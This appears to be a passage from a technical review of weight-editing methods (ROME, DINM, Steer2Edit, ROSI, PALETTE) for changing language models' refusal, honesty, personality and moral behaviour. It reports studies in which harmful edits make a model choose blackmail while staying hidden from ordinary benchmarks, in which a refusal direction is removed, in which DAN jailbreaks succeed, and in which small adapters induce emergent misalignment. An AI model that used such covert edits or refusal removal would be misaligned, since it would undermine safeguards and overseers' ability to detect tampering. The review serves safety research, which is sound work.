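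In further tests on Mistral, average safety scores, including the edited prompt, were 67.9% for layer 1, 76.7% for layer 15, 77.6% for layer 31 and 96.6% for layer 32. The added sentence alone scored 71.6%. The jump between the last two layers suggests that training the layer just before the output has a special effect, but the training settings may also have suited layer 32 and been poor for the others.

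Wang, Zhang and colleagues also argue that DINM partly erases toxicity, while ordinary safety training only steers the model's activations around it. They found that DINM reduced a measure of toxicity in the edited matrix by 2.72% and left the activations entering it unchanged. Those activations could not have changed, because editing a matrix doesn't affect the input it receives from earlier computations on the same text. The researchers describe the proposed mechanism as hypothetical.

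### Safe answers that are only repetition

The repetition was a more serious problem than the original scores suggested. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested DINM on six models and checked each answer for severe repetition as well as safety. Most classifiers count "Car. Car. Car. Car." as a safe response to a request for help hacking an ATM, but the model hasn't refused anything. The paper calls this pseudo-detoxification.

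In their first test, with 50 SafeEdit items, DINM removed nearly all unsafe answers. But Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost nothing except repetition, and only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable degeneration. The test used one learning rate for all the models, 50 times the rate that Wang, Zhang and colleagues had used for Mistral, so some of the damage may come from editing too strongly. Lower rates caused less repetition but left more unsafe answers.

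Dong and colleagues then chose settings for each model that kept both kinds of failure low, and applied edits for ten unsafe examples one after another. Failures fell steadily only in Llama2-7B. They should have done so in the other models too if the edits had added up to a broader tendency to refuse. Three models became much more repetitive, and in Ministral-8B the edits interfered with each other and unsafe answers increased. Even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight examples. The changes also carried over poorly between languages. After an edit in English, most models remained vulnerable to the same attacks in other languages, though Qwen2-7B was again the main exception.

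These results make DINM weaker evidence of a changed disposition. They don't apply directly to DELMAN, which calculates its update differently, and the Vicuna model edited with DELMAN kept its MT-Bench score.

### Truthfulness, sycophancy and deception

Truthfulness scores can mislead in a similar way. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, gave Llama 2 long series of unrelated fact edits and measured the side effects on TruthfulQA and on ToxiGen, a test of recognizing toxic text. With most methods, a few dozen edits lowered the scores. After 100 edits, many scores rose, which Li and colleagues attribute to damage rather than improvement. In an extreme case from Sun and colleagues' experiments, a rejected variant of their method left Llama 3 with a score of zero on every other skill but 58% on TruthfulQA, compared with 40% before editing. If a fact editor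 did raise TruthfulQA scores, researchers would therefore need to check that the model still worked.

No published study appears to have applied ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit to sycophancy or deception. The survey *Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes other remedies, including better training data, controls after deployment and new decoding methods. One example is fine-tuning on synthetic conversations in which the assistant respectfully disagrees with a false premise.

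Refusal is probably an easier target for a fact editor than either of these. DELMAN could use one apology as the new "object" for all 200 requests, because the same sentence is an acceptable answer to every harmful request. No single reply would work for a sycophantic model, because the right reply to an objection depends on whether the user is correct. An editor would need a value that makes the model rely on its earlier answer as much as that answer deserves, and nobody has shown that a single vector can do that.

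The closest test for deception uses a weight edit called a falsehood mask, from *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026). The test items come from LIARS' BENCH and give the model a system prompt followed by a statement to judge. In the published examples, the unedited model lies about statements it believes, such as that neon is normally a gas, and the edited model correctly calls them true. The examples come only from cases where the edit worked, so they don't show how often it works. They also concern short factual judgments, where an honest answer only requires saying whether the statement is true.

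## Editing common sense, bias, personality and moral choices through a chosen subject

DELMAN used a fact editor to change refusal by treating a dangerous word as the subject. Researchers have also found or supplied subjects for several other targets, some close to facts and others that look much more like dispositions. The choice of subject becomes more arbitrary as the targets become less like facts, from "soil" in a claim about what soil absorbs, to the word "I", to the description of a whole moral dilemma.

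### Common sense

A claim such as "Soil absorbs oil" has a subject, but "Soil absorbs" can correctly end with words other than "oil". In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) therefore had models judge whole statements as true or false. They used two sizes of GPT-2 and two datasets of short statements, PEP3k and 20Q.

Before fine-tuning on the task, GPT-2 XL was right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and causal tracing showed no pattern. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 77% on PEP3k and 74% on 20Q. Tracing then found clear peaks in early MLP layers, at the last token of whichever word the noise had hidden. This suggests that tracing is informative only for tasks a model already does fairly reliably.

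The researchers then used MEMIT to correct the fine-tuned model's remaining mistakes. Since plausibility depends on the whole sentence, they tried taking the key from the last token of the subject, verb or object, and also searched over ranges of layers. They chose these settings on one set of statements and applied them to the mistakes in another. Verb edits worked best on PEP3k, where they raised the F1 score, a measure of overall accuracy, from 76.5% to 91.9%. Object edits worked best on 20Q, where they raised it from 75.8% to 88.1%. In both cases, the model also got wrong 7% to 8% of the statements it had previously judged correctly.

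To see how far each correction spread, the researchers had GPT-3 write variations on the corrected statements. Some replace one word with a synonym, as in "Dirt absorbs oil", and should get the corrected judgment. Others make different claims, such as "Rocks absorb oil", and the model's judgment of these should not change. The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL in percent. The column for synonyms of other words averages two scores.

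| Dataset | Source of the key | Edited statement | Synonym for that word | Synonym for another word | Paraphrase | Other claims unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEP3k | Subject | 72.1 | 27.8 | 57.8 | 47.9 | 72.7 |
| PEP3k | Verb | 87.9 | 34.5 | 64.2 | 37.4 | 58.2 |
| PEP3k | Object | 75.5 | 27.9 | 55.9 | 44.0 | 58.0 |
| 20Q | Subject | 61.9 | 34.5 | 58.1 | 51.8 | 79.1 |
| 20Q | Verb | 35.7 | 29.8 | 42.3 | 35.9 | 86.7 |
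| 20Q | Object | 72.2 | 33.8 | 61.1 | 47.9 | 84.3 |

Before the edits, the model judged 21% to 33% of the synonym versions correctly. Edits raised this by only 1 to 11 points when the synonym replaced the word that supplied the key, and by much more when it replaced a different word. The corrections therefore depend heavily on one word. Similarly, Thibodeau's edit to "cheese" had no effect on "fromage".

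The edits also changed judgments on claims they should not have affected. Verb edits corrected the most PEP3k mistakes but preserved only 58% of the judgments on other claims. Each claim has two possible answers, so a model that responded at random would preserve about half. Fine-tuning struck a worse balance on this dataset. One version corrected nearly every mistake but preserved only 26% of the other judgments, and a version that stopped training earlier preserved 77% but corrected only 40% of the mistakes.

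Correcting a judgment also did little to make the model accept the reasons behind it. The probes included supporting statements that the model should judge true, such as "Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil". On PEP3k, the share it judged true was 31.1% both before and after the verb edits. By the standards for a disposition, these edits have some breadth and uneven selectivity. The researchers checked retained ability only within the plausibility task.

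Gupta and colleagues then repeated the tracing on the corrected statements. Restoring the verb's last token recovered 0.468 of the answer's probability after verb edits, compared with 0.200 after fine-tuning. They take this as support for the link between tracing and editing. But an edit at the verb would make that token more important no matter where the model stored the information before, so the result is weak evidence about the original location.

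### Gender bias

Gender bias usually appears with a noun that can serve as the subject of an edit. For example, a model may favor "she" in a sentence about a nurse and "he" in one about an engineer. Unlike a fact, the bias covers a whole class of nouns, and the editor usually wants to balance two answers rather than introduce a new one.

*Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) used causal tracing to study this bias in LLaMA models and edited them with a method called DAMA. Large effects for attention and for whole layers were spread over more tokens and layers than those for MLPs, so the paper suggests that they mostly reflect bias coming from the MLPs. In the larger models, the bias was most prominent in the MLP layers up to layer 15 and in those between about 65% and 93% of the way through the network.

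After the intervention, the model gave male and female pronouns more balanced probabilities, and they often swapped places in its ranking of next words. Results varied on prompts from WinoBias, which tests whether a model links a pronoun to the right person in a sentence or to the stereotypical one. The change therefore generalized somewhat, but it was less reliable when the model had to work out whom a pronoun referred to. More balanced pronouns alone also do not show that the intervention was selective, since a model should still use "he" for a king.

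### Personality as an opinion about something

PersonalityEdit, the earliest benchmark for editing personality, still ties each edit to a named subject. *Editing Personality For Large Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines each edit as a pair of a topic and a trait. For example, a model edited for the band Coldplay and the trait of neuroticism might answer that it sometimes feels overwhelmed by the band's popularity. The benchmark covers 2,000 topics and three traits: extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

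The benchmark also requires the model's opinions on every other topic to stay the same, so a perfect edit would make the model neurotic about Coldplay and nothing else. This is a demanding test of selectivity, but it rules out a disposition, which would apply across many topics.

Mao and colleagues tested MEND, two methods that leave the original weights alone (SERAC and IKE), and a plain instruction to show the trait, but not ROME or MEMIT. After MEND edits to Llama 2 7B, and with incoherent answers removed, a classifier found the intended trait in 29.8% of answers, slightly below the one in three expected from guessing. IKE, which uses examples in the prompt, scored 72.0%, and the plain instruction scored 68.5%.

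MEND looked better on a measure based on the probabilities of prewritten answers, where it scored 48.6 and IKE scored 45.8. As with edits to facts, an edit can score well on a measure that doesn't require the model to write its own answer and still have failed.

Ju, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models*, made the test harder by prompting for one trait while editing for another. When the prompt asked for an agreeable or extraverted answer, neither MEND nor IKE ever made the base version of Llama 3.1 8B give a neurotic one. Their own method succeeded in 48.6% of the agreeable cases and 25.7% of the extraverted ones. It trains a classifier for the traits at each layer, then pushes the model's activations across the classifier's boundary as the model writes each token, leaving the weights unchanged.

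Those classifiers learned from prompts that named the trait, so they may partly detect the instruction rather than a personality. But the activation method preserved more of the model's ability than MEND did. In the instruction-tuned version, it lowered MMLU from 64.8% to about 63%, while MEND lowered it to about 59%. It is debatable whether overriding a user's explicit request should count as a success, since a selective change might well give way when somebody asks for a cheerful answer.

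### "I" as the subject

Fact-editing methods need a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower. A personality has no obvious subject, so Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries*, used the model's frequent references to itself to supply one. Their method, PALETTE, takes questions from a test based on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular questionnaire that sorts people along four pairs of traits. One pair is Thinking (deciding by logic) and Feeling (deciding by values and the effect on others).

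To make a model more of a Thinking type, PALETTE asks whether it is persuaded more by things that resonate emotionally or by factual arguments, and starts the answer with "I usually feel more persuaded by". The subject of the edit is "I" and the new object is "factual". In another item, the subject is "me" and the new object is "numbers". PALETTE makes 12 such edits for each trait using r-ROME, the corrected version of ROME.

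They tested the models on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional situations. Unlike the questionnaire, this test had the edited model reply to what a speaker had said. The judge, GPT-4o, read each exchange with descriptions of the two traits and divided 100% between the traits. A score of 0.620 for Thinking therefore means that the judge rated the replies 62% Thinking and 38% Feeling on average, not that 62% of the replies took a logical approach.

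| Model | Trait | No edit | r-ROME | MEMIT | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Thinking | 0.365 | 0.620 | 0.450 | 0.305 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Feeling | 0.635 | 0.726 | 0.638 | 0.723 |
| Mistral-7B | Thinking | 0.381 | 0.444 | 0.399 | 0.585 |
| Mistral-7B | Feeling | 0.619 | 0.664 | 0.627 | 0.786 |

The shift toward Thinking was large in Qwen and small in Mistral, where an ordinary instruction worked much better. In Qwen, the same instruction made the replies seem less logical, which suggests that the small model couldn't follow it. Combining the edit with the instruction gave the highest score for every trait in both models.

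Using "I" as the subject looks risky, because a common key can spread an edit to almost everything. The settings Hwang and colleagues list for Qwen increase this risk by switching off the matrix *C*, which is part of the paper's formula and limits how much an edit affects ordinary prompts. The edit may also act on the word "I" in the user's message, and people often use that word when describing their feelings.

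With a personality edit, however, researchers want the trait to appear in every conversation, so the wide spread that would ruin an edit about a landmark may help.

MEMIT produced smaller changes, and in Qwen it moved two of the eight traits in the wrong direction. Hwang and colleagues suggest that MEMIT generalizes too rigidly for something as dependent on context as personality. A simpler explanation is that MEMIT, unlike ROME, installs only part of the requested change when the key is common. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

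The question before "I" probably changes the word's key enough for multiple edits to add up, at least up to 12. If "I" had the same key in every prompt, each edit would overwrite the previous one, and only the last would survive. But the Thinking score in Qwen rose from 0.515 after 4 edits to 0.594 after 8 and 0.620 after 12, before slipping to 0.601 after 16.

### Whether the personality or the wording changed

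These scores could rise because the model picks different words, even if it would make the same decisions. Each edit makes one word more likely, such as "factual" instead of "emotionally". The judge's instructions describe Thinkers as logical, objective and detached, so a few words like "factual" might be enough to change the score. The two percentages also have to add up to 100, so the judge may credit a reply with more Thinking because it is less warm.

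One published example fits this explanation. A speaker mentions a good day at work and settling down to watch TV. The unedited Qwen model opens its reply with "You're doing great!" and the Thinking version with "You have an interesting perspective." Both then make much the same remarks about relaxing after a productive day. The Feeling version opens with "Feeling great!", which nearly repeats the trait's name.

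Such dialogues rarely call for a decision, although the judge's instructions define Thinking and Feeling as preferences in how to make decisions. A better test would use advice requests like those Taubenfeld and colleagues wrote, where each trait favors a different course of action. If a model with a Thinking edit recommended the efficient option over the kind one in new situations, it would be much less likely that the edit had changed only the model's vocabulary.

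Some of the evidence counts against a trivial explanation. In both models, edits for opposite traits moved the scores in opposite directions for all four pairs. General damage to the model would have pushed the scores the same way whichever trait was the target. Putting the 12 questions and answers into the prompt as examples raised Qwen's Thinking score only to 0.430, so the edit does more than expose the model to certain words. Human annotators also preferred the edited replies for every trait except Perceiving, which means favoring flexibility over planning. But they compared replies to the same dialogues using the same descriptions, so wording could have influenced them too.

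Hwang and colleagues also tested whether an edit withstands an instruction to show the opposite trait. With *p* as the trait's score under that instruction, they define robustness as

$$R = \frac{1}{|p - 0.5|}$$

A model with no discernible personality would get the highest possible *R*, so a high value is poor evidence that the edited trait has persisted.

There is therefore reasonable evidence that PALETTE's edits change tone broadly, but none that they do the same for decisions. Their selectivity is largely untested. For example, a logical assistant should still comfort someone whose parent has just died, but a cold reply would count in the edit's favor in this evaluation.

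Qwen seems to retain its abilities acceptably well after editing. The Thinking edit lowered its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 0.14 to 0.12. GPT-based ratings of naturalness and coherence rose slightly. However, the paper prints the same 27 quality scores for Mistral as for Qwen, almost certainly an error in at least one of the tables.

### A moral scenario as the subject

*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* goes further and treats a whole situation as the subject and what the model would do in it as the object. In one example, a security guard sees someone shoplifting. The original model would stop the shoplifter and call the authorities, while the edited model would blackmail the shoplifter. A second type of edit takes an action as the subject and changes the model's moral judgment of it.

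A long scenario has no obvious last token to edit, and rewording it might not produce the same key. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 summarize each scenario as briefly as possible and write a question that repeats the summary word for word. For example, a student's conversation with teammates became "discussing group project contributions", and the question became "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?" This makes the edit easier to trigger than it would be in practice, because an AI agent that reached the same situation after many steps of a task would probably never encounter that phrase.

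The paper's benchmark, BehaviorBench, combines ten datasets with 1,001 scenarios. The scenarios range from everyday social norms to dilemmas such as a family's request that a doctor end a dying patient's life. ROME and a form of fine-tuning usually produced the target behavior in the edited scenario, whether the target was harmful or benevolent. Both did better than putting the desired behavior in the prompt. The paper shows these success rates in bar charts without exact percentages. Success means only that the model's behavior matches the target in that scenario, so it corresponds to the efficacy score used for fact edits.

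More surprisingly, *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* reports that a single edit with ROME or fine-tuning also shifted moral accuracy in other scenarios, both easy and difficult, across models. Moral accuracy is the share of a dataset's questions on which the model's answer matches the dataset's label. The paper calls this shift a change in the agent's "global moral alignment". Its chart labels show that the evidence comes only from harmful edits, so it supports the claim that one edit can make a model's answers worse in general, but not that one edit can make them better.

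### A worse disposition or a leaking edit

The paper's own definition of a successful edit counts against calling this shift a success. If *f* is the original model, *f*\* the edited one and *X*<sub>e</sub> the set of prompts that the edits cover, the definition requires

$$f^*(x) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x \notin X_e$$

By this standard, any change in unrelated scenarios is a failure of selectivity, though someone who wanted to change the model's moral disposition would describe the same result as breadth. Which description is better depends on what changed in the model's answers, and the formula doesn't capture that.

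General damage would be one way to lose moral accuracy, but the paper's appendix makes this unlikely. It reports Llama 3 8B's accuracy on four ordinary tests, averaged over five edits, in percent:

| Test | No edit | ROME, harmful edit | ROME, benevolent edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 62.2 | 61.8 | 61.0 |
| Factual questions (NaturalQuestions) | 33.0 | 33.5 | 33.1 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
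| Inference between sentences (NLI) | 85.2 | 84.6 | 84.5 |

The mathematics score is suspiciously high for a model of this size that had to answer with just a number. The other three tests still suggest that one edit did little harm to the model's general abilities. The researchers present these results as a security problem, since ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the tampering.

This is stronger evidence that the edit didn't break the model than that it changed the model's disposition. The edit could have spread to prompts that look like the edited one. Moral questions in a dataset share a format, so an edit that makes the model call one bad action acceptable might make "acceptable" a more likely answer to all of them. The researchers balanced the labels in their datasets, so a model that always gave the same answer would score about 50%. Its moral accuracy would fall sharply even if it had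 no preference for harmful conduct.

The direction of the errors could distinguish these cases, but the paper reports overall accuracy without separating the errors by direction. A model that leans toward one answer would get nearly all the questions with one label right and the others wrong. A model with a disposition to do harm would choose the bad action under either label, and its accuracy could fall well below 50%. Campbell and colleagues used the same reasoning when they counted a model as lying only if it was wrong much more often than chance.

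The most ambiguous dilemmas are also poor evidence of a moral shift. In the example of the dying patient, the benchmark labels refusing euthanasia as good and performing it as bad, but thoughtful people disagree about this. A changed answer may show that the edit has spread, but not that the model has become less ethical.

The evidence so far suggests that these edits preserve the model's general ability and also affect its behavior outside the edited scenario. It is unclear whether this wider effect is useful generalization or a sign that the edits are poorly targeted. Repeating the experiment with benevolent edits would help answer this, as would testing the model in a different answer format from the one used for the edit.

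### An expert's way of judging

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to edit a model to evaluate business ideas the way a particular person does. A person's way of evaluating ideas is even harder to express as a fact. Nine experts had scored proposals for products based on patents. For each expert, the researchers used AlphaEdit to edit Llama 3.1 8B using a few of that expert's scores, then had the model score other proposals. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

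The simplest edits included the expert's professional background along with the examples. The paper doesn't specify which words served as AlphaEdit's subject, though a description of the expert would be a natural choice. These edits raised the share of exact matches from 17.9% to 27.9% and reduced errors of two points or more from 54.3% to 41.6%. Averaged over the nine experts with equal weight, the methods compare as follows:

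| Method | Exact matches (%) |
|---|---|
| No examples | 16.1 |
| Examples in the prompt | 27.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 33.3 |

AlphaEdit narrowly beat fine-tuning for five of the experts but fell far behind for some others. For one expert, it scored 20.3%, compared with 45.9% for fine-tuning. For another, AlphaEdit left the original score unchanged. Lin and colleagues conclude that editing works for small adjustments when the expert's judgments are already close to the model's, and that larger differences call for fine-tuning.

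Much of the gain may not be specific to the individual expert. A single edit raised average accuracy from 16.1% to 21.7%, and the best result, after six edits, was 25.4%. Some examples also helped with most of the experts. Both results could occur if an edit corrects a general habit, such as scoring every proposal too generously. Editing the model with one expert's scores and testing it against another's would show how much of the improvement is specific to the expert.

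The improvement was also concentrated in certain kinds of judgment. The table gives average percent accuracy before editing and at the most favorable number of edits.

| What the expert judged | Before editing | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Technical validity | 18.2 | 44.5 |
| Market size | 20.2 | 41.2 |
| Specificity | 29.7 | 37.6 |
| Competitive advantage | 11.7 | 12.9 |
| Need for the product | 4.1 | 8.9 |
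| Innovativeness | 1.2 | 6.6 |

The researchers suggest that a reader can judge technical validity or specificity largely from the proposal itself, while judging innovativeness depends more on outside knowledge and personal values. The edits carried over to new proposals, but not for every aspect of the expert's judgment. The researchers didn't test selectivity or retained ability, so it's unclear, for instance, whether a model edited to score like one expert could still give its original assessment on request.

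The experts also explained their scoring criteria in a questionnaire. Adding these explanations to the edit lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for only one. The accuracy for one expert fell from 31.7% to 18.3%. A long set of criteria may be a poor input for AlphaEdit. The experts may also have described their scoring inaccurately, since they filled in the questionnaire after the original evaluations.

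The target scores were unstable. When experts rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. The paper doesn't report how many proposals they rescored, so the figure is rough. But if experts match their own earlier scores this rarely, even a faithful copy of an expert's judgment would often miss the exact score.

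## Weight edits designed for behaviors

Fact editors need a subject because they take their key from it, but a rank-one edit doesn't have to get its key that way. It needs only an output direction *u* to add, an input direction *k* that determines when to add it, and a strength λ:

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, u k^T$$

Researchers who design weight edits for behaviors usually get *u* from a steering vector, and they edit many components across the network instead of one or a few MLP layers.

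### From a steering vector to a weight edit

Steer2Edit, which Sun and colleagues compared with AlphaEdit, starts from examples of the behavior. For refusal, the model being edited writes the positive examples, which are refusals of harmful requests, and the negative ones, which are helpful answers to ordinary questions. At each layer, the researchers average what the attention block adds to the residual stream during the positive responses and subtract the average for the negative ones. They do the same for the MLP block, which gives two steering vectors per layer.

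The method then edits individual attention heads and individual MLP neurons. Write *W* for the output weights of one such component, *h* for its input, and *v* for the steering vector of its block. The output direction is *v̂*, which is *v* scaled to length one, so the edit can't change the component's output in any other direction. The input direction is *W*<sup>T</sup>*v*, also scaled to length one. The key therefore comes from the component's own weights. Substituting both into the rank-one formula gives

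$$\Delta W = c\,\hat{v}\hat{v}^T W, \qquad c = \frac{\lambda}{\|W^T\hat{v}\|}$$

After the edit, the component writes 1 + *c* times as much along *v* as before, whatever the input. A head that pushes toward refusal mainly on harmful requests will push harder on those requests and change little on others. The edit therefore needs no named subject, but it can only scale signals the model already computes.

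The strength depends on how well the component's average output lines up with *v*. With μ as the average input, the alignment and strength are

$$g = \cos(v, W\mu), \qquad \lambda = \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\alpha,\ 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

Here ρ sets the overall penalty on editing, and a higher α limits the edits to fewer components. Suppose ρ is 0.2 and α is 0.8, both within the range the researchers searched for attention heads in Llama 2. The cutoff is then 0.16. A head with an alignment of 0.10 is not edited, one with 0.20 gets an edit strength of 1, and one with 0.24 gets a strength of 2. A head with −0.20 gets a strength of −1, which reduces how much it suppresses refusal.

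This takes one calculation and no gradient descent, but the researchers had to search for good values of ρ and α. They ranked the candidates by how much the target behavior improved on a validation set.

### Higher refusal rates and their costs

The refusal tests used the same two jailbreaks as the AlphaEdit comparison, in which AlphaEdit had almost no effect. The table gives Steer2Edit's results in percent, with "other skills" measured as before.

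| Model | Refusals, no edit | Refusals, edited | Other skills, no edit | Other skills, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 49.9 | 88.2 | 35.5 | 28.0 |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 66.6 | 97.0 | 51.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 76.0 |

The 70-billion-parameter model refused more often after the edit, but its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. The Qwen model, which also handles images, lost almost nothing, so a large loss isn't inevitable. Some of the damage to the Llama models may come from choosing settings by refusal rate, which favors strong edits.

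Sun and colleagues tested selectivity with about 1,000 safe or borderline-safe requests that cautious models often refuse. The unedited 7-billion-parameter model refused 60.1% of them, and the edited one refused 66.4%. At a similar rate of wrong refusals (65.8%), ordinary steering refused only 60.5% of the jailbreak prompts. Stronger steering refused 80.1% of the jailbreak prompts but also 76.0% of the safe requests. Steer2Edit therefore separates harmful requests from harmless ones better than steering does, although even the unedited model refused most of the harmless ones.

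The truthfulness edit raised LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct's scores from 40.3% to 53.1% on TruthfulQA and from 41.5% to 54.2% on Expert-FACTOR. Its score on other skills fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. The steering vector relied on another model's labels of which answers were truthful, and a second judge disagreed with 16% of them. With an edit based on the second judge's labels, the model still scored 50.6% on TruthfulQA and 66.3% on other skills.

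### What the key and the site contribute

Sun and colleagues also tested a version that used the component's average input as the key instead of *W*<sup>T</sup>*v*. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 still refused 87.9% of jailbreaks, but its score on other skills fell to 21.8% instead of 28.0%. For truthfulness in Llama 3, the same change cut the score on other skills from 62.7% to 25.3% and slightly lowered the TruthfulQA score. In Gemma 2 2B, it made little difference.

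The key seems to matter mainly for limiting side effects, which is also the role of the matrix *C* in ROME. An edit with a poor key can still produce refusals, because a strong push toward refusal doesn't have to be precisely targeted to work.

The location of the edits differed between behaviors. Refusal edits fell mostly on a few attention heads in later layers, with almost none on MLP neurons. Truthfulness edits also fell mainly on a few heads, and in Gemma most of them weakened the head. Edits to shorten a model's reasoning were spread over many MLP neurons in many layers. MLP edits alone reduced Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average reasoning on a set of competition mathematics problems from 6,675 tokens to 4,045.

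Sun and colleagues conclude that the method reveals which components mediate each behavior, but their comparison is somewhat unequal. An edit to an attention head can apply to some inputs and not others because the head takes in many numbers, whereas an edit to a single neuron, which takes in only one number, applies whenever the neuron is active.

Other results suggest that refusal can be changed through MLPs too. AUSteer, a rival method that scales selected activations while the model runs, reached a 77.2% refusal rate by changing just 100 units in the MLP layers of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The model's score on other skills stayed at 30.2%. DELMAN also worked through MLP layers, so Steer2Edit's map doesn't show every place where an edit could work.

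### Pushing every layer toward refusal

A simpler rank-one edit does without any search for the right components. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, call it Rank-One Safety Injection, or ROSI. They subtract a model's average activation on 50 harmless instructions from its average on 50 harmful ones, and scale the result to length one to get a safety direction *ŝ*. Earlier researchers had removed such a direction from a model's weights to stop it from refusing:

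$$W' = (I - \hat{s}\hat{s}^T)W$$

This is Steer2Edit's update with *c* = −1. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* describes a similar method, ProFS, which removes several directions associated with toxic text from selected MLP output matrices.

ROSI goes the other way and strengthens the direction in every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^T$$

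The key, *w̄*, is the average of the matrix's rows. Multiplying it by an input *h* gives the average of the coordinates of *Wh*, and nothing in the formula makes that number larger for harmful requests than for harmless ones. So the edit is closer to a general push than a targeted one, and its selectivity presumably depends on how close each request already is to being refused.

The results are still good. The table shows percentage scores before and after the edit for four of the nine models that already had safety training. The last column covers WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts.

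| Model | Harmful requests refused | Ordinary requests answered | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 89.4 → 44.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 91.8 → 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 |

MMLU scores changed by at most 0.6 points in any of the nine models. ROSI's tests were easier to pass than Steer2Edit's, which may partly explain why its side effects look much smaller. ROSI's benchmarks were multiple-choice or yes-or-no, whereas the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost the most at working through mathematics problems. Abu Shairah and colleagues also measured wrong refusals on a random sample of ordinary instructions, few of which are likely to sound dangerous.

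They then tried ROSI on Dolphin models, which had been fine-tuned to comply with every request. These models refuse so rarely that the usual comparison may yield no clear safety direction, so the researchers computed it with a system prompt that told the model to refuse, then removed the prompt. The edit raised the share of harmful requests that a 3-billion-parameter model based on Qwen refused from 50.0% to 86.0%. When they computed the direction without the prompt, the edit instead lowered the rate to 33.6%.

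After the edit, an 8-billion-parameter Dolphin model refused every direct harmful request, but the well-known DAN jailbreaks still worked 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%. Refusing every direct request is therefore weak evidence that a model has regained a disposition to refuse.

### Two opposite results from rank-one training

Gradient descent can also produce a rank-one edit. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. A rank-one adapter has the same form as the edits above, but training sets both its input and output directions.

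Sun and colleagues trained rank-one adapters on the positive examples they had used for their steering vectors. The adapters covered seven kinds of matrix, four in the attention blocks and three in the MLPs, but had little effect on refusal, truthfulness or the length of reasoning. Full fine-tuning on the same examples raised refusal rates, but the models also began to refuse harmless requests.

In 2025, Turner and colleagues reported nearly the opposite in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Turner's group used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, and found that a single rank-one adapter could be enough to cause it.

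In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. They asked the trained model eight harmless questions 50 times each and had another model score the answers. The share of coherent but misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training began.

The training data are a more likely cause of the difference than the training objective or the number of sites. Both groups trained the model to imitate example answers, and the adapters that failed were in more places than the one that worked. Rao and colleagues used 6,000 pieces of financial advice that another model had written to be harmful, which an ordinary assistant would rarely produce. Sun and colleagues used small sets of answers that the model had written itself, so the adapter had less to learn. But the data can't be the whole explanation, because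 full fine-tuning on those small sets did change the models.

The size of the edit may matter too. LoRA multiplies its learned weight update by a fixed scaling factor. Rao and colleagues set this factor to 256, as in the earlier work, but Sun and colleagues don't report theirs. If theirs was much lower, the same amount of training would have produced a far smaller edit.

The two groups also measured different things. A model counts as emergently misaligned if it gives bad answers to some harmless questions, whereas Sun and colleagues wanted the model to refuse reliably under attack. Rao and colleagues found no strong effect on StrongREJECT, a standard test that uses harmful requests, so an adapter that caused broad misalignment might have looked just as ineffective on a refusal test. A fairer comparison would train a rank-one adapter, with the large scaling factor, on thousands of refusals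 from a different model.

### Why a small edit can have a broad effect

A small update, such as a rank-one change, might favor broad effects. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on code with unmentioned security holes. The model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 3.4% of the time when trained with low-rank adapters and 0.3% of the time with full fine-tuning. They explain the difference by proposing that the model already has an internal direction for a misaligned persona. In their account, strengthening that direction is an easy way to fit the examples when the update is small, whereas a larger update can learn the narrow task itself.

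The effect also depends on the training examples. Full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice did produce broad misalignment, in roughly a fifth to a quarter of answers. Drake and Eberstadt studied only one family of models, and some of their results come from a single training run.

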